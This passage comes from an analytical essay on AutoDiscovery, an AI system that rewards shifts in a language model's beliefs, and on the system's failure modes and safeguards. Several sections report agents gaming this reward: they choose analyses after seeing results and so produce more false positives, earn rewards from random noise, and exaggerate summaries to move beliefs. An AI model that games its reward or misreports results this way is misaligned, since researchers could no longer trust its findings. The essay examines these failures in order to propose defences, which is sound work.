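| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was clearly the best predictor of what would surprise people, but they rated its hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others.

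The paper calls these people domain experts, while Majumder and Agarwal (2025), in *AutoDS*, more modestly describe them as people with science and technology degrees. An engineer may know little about the evolution of freshwater fish, the subject of one of the 21 datasets. The published questionnaire also asked for one belief about each hypothesis, with no second question after people saw the result. The 67% therefore seems to count cases in which people had expected the opposite of what the system found, and it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. (It is also higher than the figures for people with low, medium and high familiarity, which were 64%, 66% and 62%, so it can't be a simple average of them.)

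The model's beliefs can stand in for an expert's only if the two change in similar ways. To test this, specialists in the dataset's subject would have to state their credences before and after reading the same analyses as the model. The test should include results that did not surprise the model, because otherwise a model that found everything surprising would look like an excellent guide. Specialists should also be free to reject an analysis, in which case they would be right not to update.

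In one of Ai2's own examples, AutoDiscovery found that mutations in the genes PIK3CA and TP53 occurred together in breast cancer data less often than chance would predict. The model's credence rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and Ai2 writes that the collaborating oncologists found the signal striking. But in 2015, *Clinical next generation sequencing to identify actionable aberrations* had already reported the same pattern among cancer patients (p = 0.00004). It also suggested an ordinary explanation, that each mutation may be common in a different subtype of breast cancer.

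The model has learned many standard findings. Paulson, Stanton and Reitz report in *Revealing What Was Missed* that AutoDiscovery reproduced several well-established results about melanoma and breast cancer and classed them as unsurprising. But the system can easily mistake a published finding for a discovery if the model has not learned it well.

### Being surprised by the same thing again

The original system asked for each prior without taking its earlier findings into account. Suppose the model gives a credence of 0.2 to each of five hypotheses: that a training scheme raised wages among men, among women, among younger workers, among older workers and in cities. The data support all five, raising each credence to 0.7. Under the revised reward, the system earns 0.5 for each hypothesis. Someone who had seen the first four results might have given the fifth a credence of 0.65 beforehand,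 and would then have moved by only 0.05.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026) examined this problem by asking experts in neuroscience and social science for their beliefs about 50 hypotheses in each field, after showing them the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts judged that the earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 social science hypotheses (25%) that had surprised the system.

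The paper describes these hypotheses as derivable from earlier discoveries. That is a stronger claim, because a finding can inform the next question without settling it. The samples are also small, with a margin of error of 13 to 15 percentage points for each field, and the team has not yet published details such as the number of experts. Still, the result would be hard to explain if repetition were rare.

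The proposed correction is to show the model its 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for the prior. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run, and counted a result as surprising if the mean moved by at least 0.3. The average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. This fall of about 37% is a net figure, although the team calls it the share of surprises that were spurious. Updated priors removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

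Changing the reward to use these updated priors had no effect on how many genuinely new surprises the search found. The tree search chose which branch to extend but still picked at random among the hypotheses waiting there, so the team changed how it picks them. The new version

- drops a candidate if earlier findings move the model's prior by more than 0.2;
- prefers candidates that are least similar to what it has already tested;
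- removes near-duplicates during the search instead of afterwards.

With 500 hypotheses per run, the new search found about 41 more surprises than the old one (30.6% more), measured against updated priors. Roughly half of this gain came from removing duplicates, since the new search found only about 21 more surprises than the old search did with duplicates removed.

The same model's beliefs guided the search and measured its success, and nobody checked whether the additional surprises were true or whether experts found them new. The first rule could also discard some of the most valuable tests, those that would correct a mistaken belief. Suppose earlier findings raise the model's credence in a false hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, and a test would lower it to 0.2. The system would never run that test, because the earlier findings had already moved the credence by 0.3. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge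 that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts.

Updating priors also relies on the earlier findings being right. If the first result about the training scheme was a false positive, the model will predict that variants of the scheme will succeed too, and their success will look like confirmation even if they share the same flaw. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) warns that such errors compound when later systems reuse unvalidated findings.

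### What else can shift a belief

Rewarding surprise is a sensible way to choose experiments if the observer is perfectly rational, because an experiment's expected Bayesian surprise then equals the information it is expected to provide. This reasoning fails when the observer can be fooled. AutoDiscovery's reward depends on how far the model's belief moved, and a false result can move that belief as far as a true one.

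A system rewarded for surprising results will tend to collect false positives even if every analysis is competent. Suppose it tests 500 hypotheses that the model rates as unlikely, and 25 of them are true. If the tests detect 80% of true effects and have a false-positive rate of 5%, they will support 20 true hypotheses and about 24 false ones. All 44 results contradict the model's predictions and can earn a reward, but more than half are wrong.

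The false-positive rate can be higher when an AI chooses its analysis after seeing results. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models data from experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis, could see the estimated effect each time, and chose which version to report. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments instead of the expected 5%. At that rate, the 500 hypotheses would produce about 53 false findings alongside the 20 true ones.

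Noise in the model's answers can earn rewards too. If a model answered "true" or "false" at random, with equal probability, both before and after an analysis, it would have learned nothing, but under the original rule its belief would change direction about 35% of the time. The follow-up's minimum shift of 0.3 makes this much less likely. Noise can also look like real belief change in the movement test used on human forecasters.

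Small datasets create a different problem. AutoDiscovery's surprises more often moved the model from believing a hypothesis to doubting it than the reverse. Some of those hypotheses may have been false, but true effects often fail to reach statistical significance in small samples. If the model treats "no significant effect" as evidence of no effect, the system can earn rewards by testing plausible ideas on too little data to support them.

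Exaggeration is another risk, because the model that gives the posterior relies on another copy's summary of the result. A summary that describes a weak correlation as "strong evidence" could shift the belief further than a careful one. AutoDiscovery does not train its models on this reward, so they can't learn to exaggerate from it, but the search will return to branches where they happen to exaggerate. A developer who did train a model this way would be teaching it to persuade, and in the experiments on political persuasion, the set-ups that changed people's minds most also produced more false claims.

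### Safeguards for different failures

No single safeguard deals with all of these problems.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system rediscovers variants of one finding | Update the prior with earlier findings and remove duplicates | Errors in the earlier findings |
| The search finds a chance pattern | Repeat a fixed analysis on data the search has never used | Biases that both datasets share |
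| The model's answers vary at random | Ask repeatedly and require a minimum shift | Consistent mistakes |
| A weak or exaggerated result moves the belief too far | Score the prior and posterior against a later outcome | Questions with no checkable outcome |
| The finding is new only to the model | Search the literature and record specialists' priors | Knowledge that nobody has published or been asked about |

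Replication on held-out data filters out most chance findings. If researchers retested the 20 true and 53 false findings on new data, with the same power and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 16 true findings and three false ones would pass. He and colleagues suggest a less wasteful method, in which an agent must fix its analysis of each batch of data before seeing that batch's outcomes. It can then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of the next batch. This lowered the false-positive rate from 11.1% to 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the models' first analyses, which they made before seeing any outcomes.

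Replicating a finding won't show that its proposed cause is wrong. If two mutations seldom occur together only because they belong to different subtypes of cancer, the pattern will appear in every new group of patients with the same mix of subtypes. Detecting the error takes an intervention or a better comparison. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) makes interventions possible by using simulated datasets with 351 planted causes. A system sees only the data, and an evaluator then changes the variables in the simulation to test each cause the system proposes. On a scale where 1 means finding every planted cause and proposing nothing false, the paper's own system scored 0.49, and none of the eight earlier methods, including AutoDiscovery, scored above 0.35.

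Scoring against outcomes changes what the system can earn. Suppose the model moves from 0.3 to 0.8, and an independent team then tries to replicate the finding. A reward for belief change pays 0.5 whatever happens. A reward for improvement in the Brier score pays

(0.3 − 1)² − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.45

if the finding replicates, and

(0.3 − 0)² − (0.8 − 0)² = −0.55

if it does not. The system would then gain on average only if such findings replicated more than 55% of the time. It could still profit from ignorance, however, because a model that starts far from a well-known truth has plenty of room to improve. This is why the score needs a specialist's prior as well as the model's.

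AI reviewers are a weak substitute for these checks. In *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of research skills, agents earned perfect scores in only 34.2% of evaluations where they had to verify an analysis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends that agents focus on experiments designed to disprove a hypothesis, which at least gives them a different goal from the system that proposed the hypothesis.

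### Following up one surprise

A breast cancer study from August 2026, *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, applied some of these safeguards. Majumder, Linak and colleagues first ran AutoDiscovery without guidance on data from 1,097 patients. It tested 100 hypotheses, and the team judged none of the findings clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours commenting on 26 of them. The team used the comments to guide a second run of 500 hypotheses, which produced findings they considered worth pursuing. The comments probably helped, but testing five times as many hypotheses also made such findings more likely.

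One of AutoDiscovery's largest belief shifts concerned PDCD1 and CD274, two genes that help tumours evade the immune system. It found that these genes were more active in lobular tumours than in ductal tumours, the more common type. This could matter for treatment because several immunotherapy trials have excluded patients with lobular tumours.

Majumder and colleagues tested the finding in a separate group of 770 patients, and it replicated, though the difference was small. The median activity of PDCD1 was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal ones (p = 0.034), with a similar gap for CD274 (p = 0.032). Part of the finding was already known. Du, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response*, had used the same two collections of patient data and reported higher activity of both genes in one subtype of lobular tumour. Majumder and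 colleagues cite that study and say theirs extends the result to other subtypes, but their replication covered only one broad group, hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative tumours.

Ai2 (2026) says in its announcement that researchers also validated the finding in the laboratory. They found more immune cells carrying the PD-1 protein, which PDCD1 encodes, in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue. They did not include ductal tumours, so they could not test the difference that had surprised the model.
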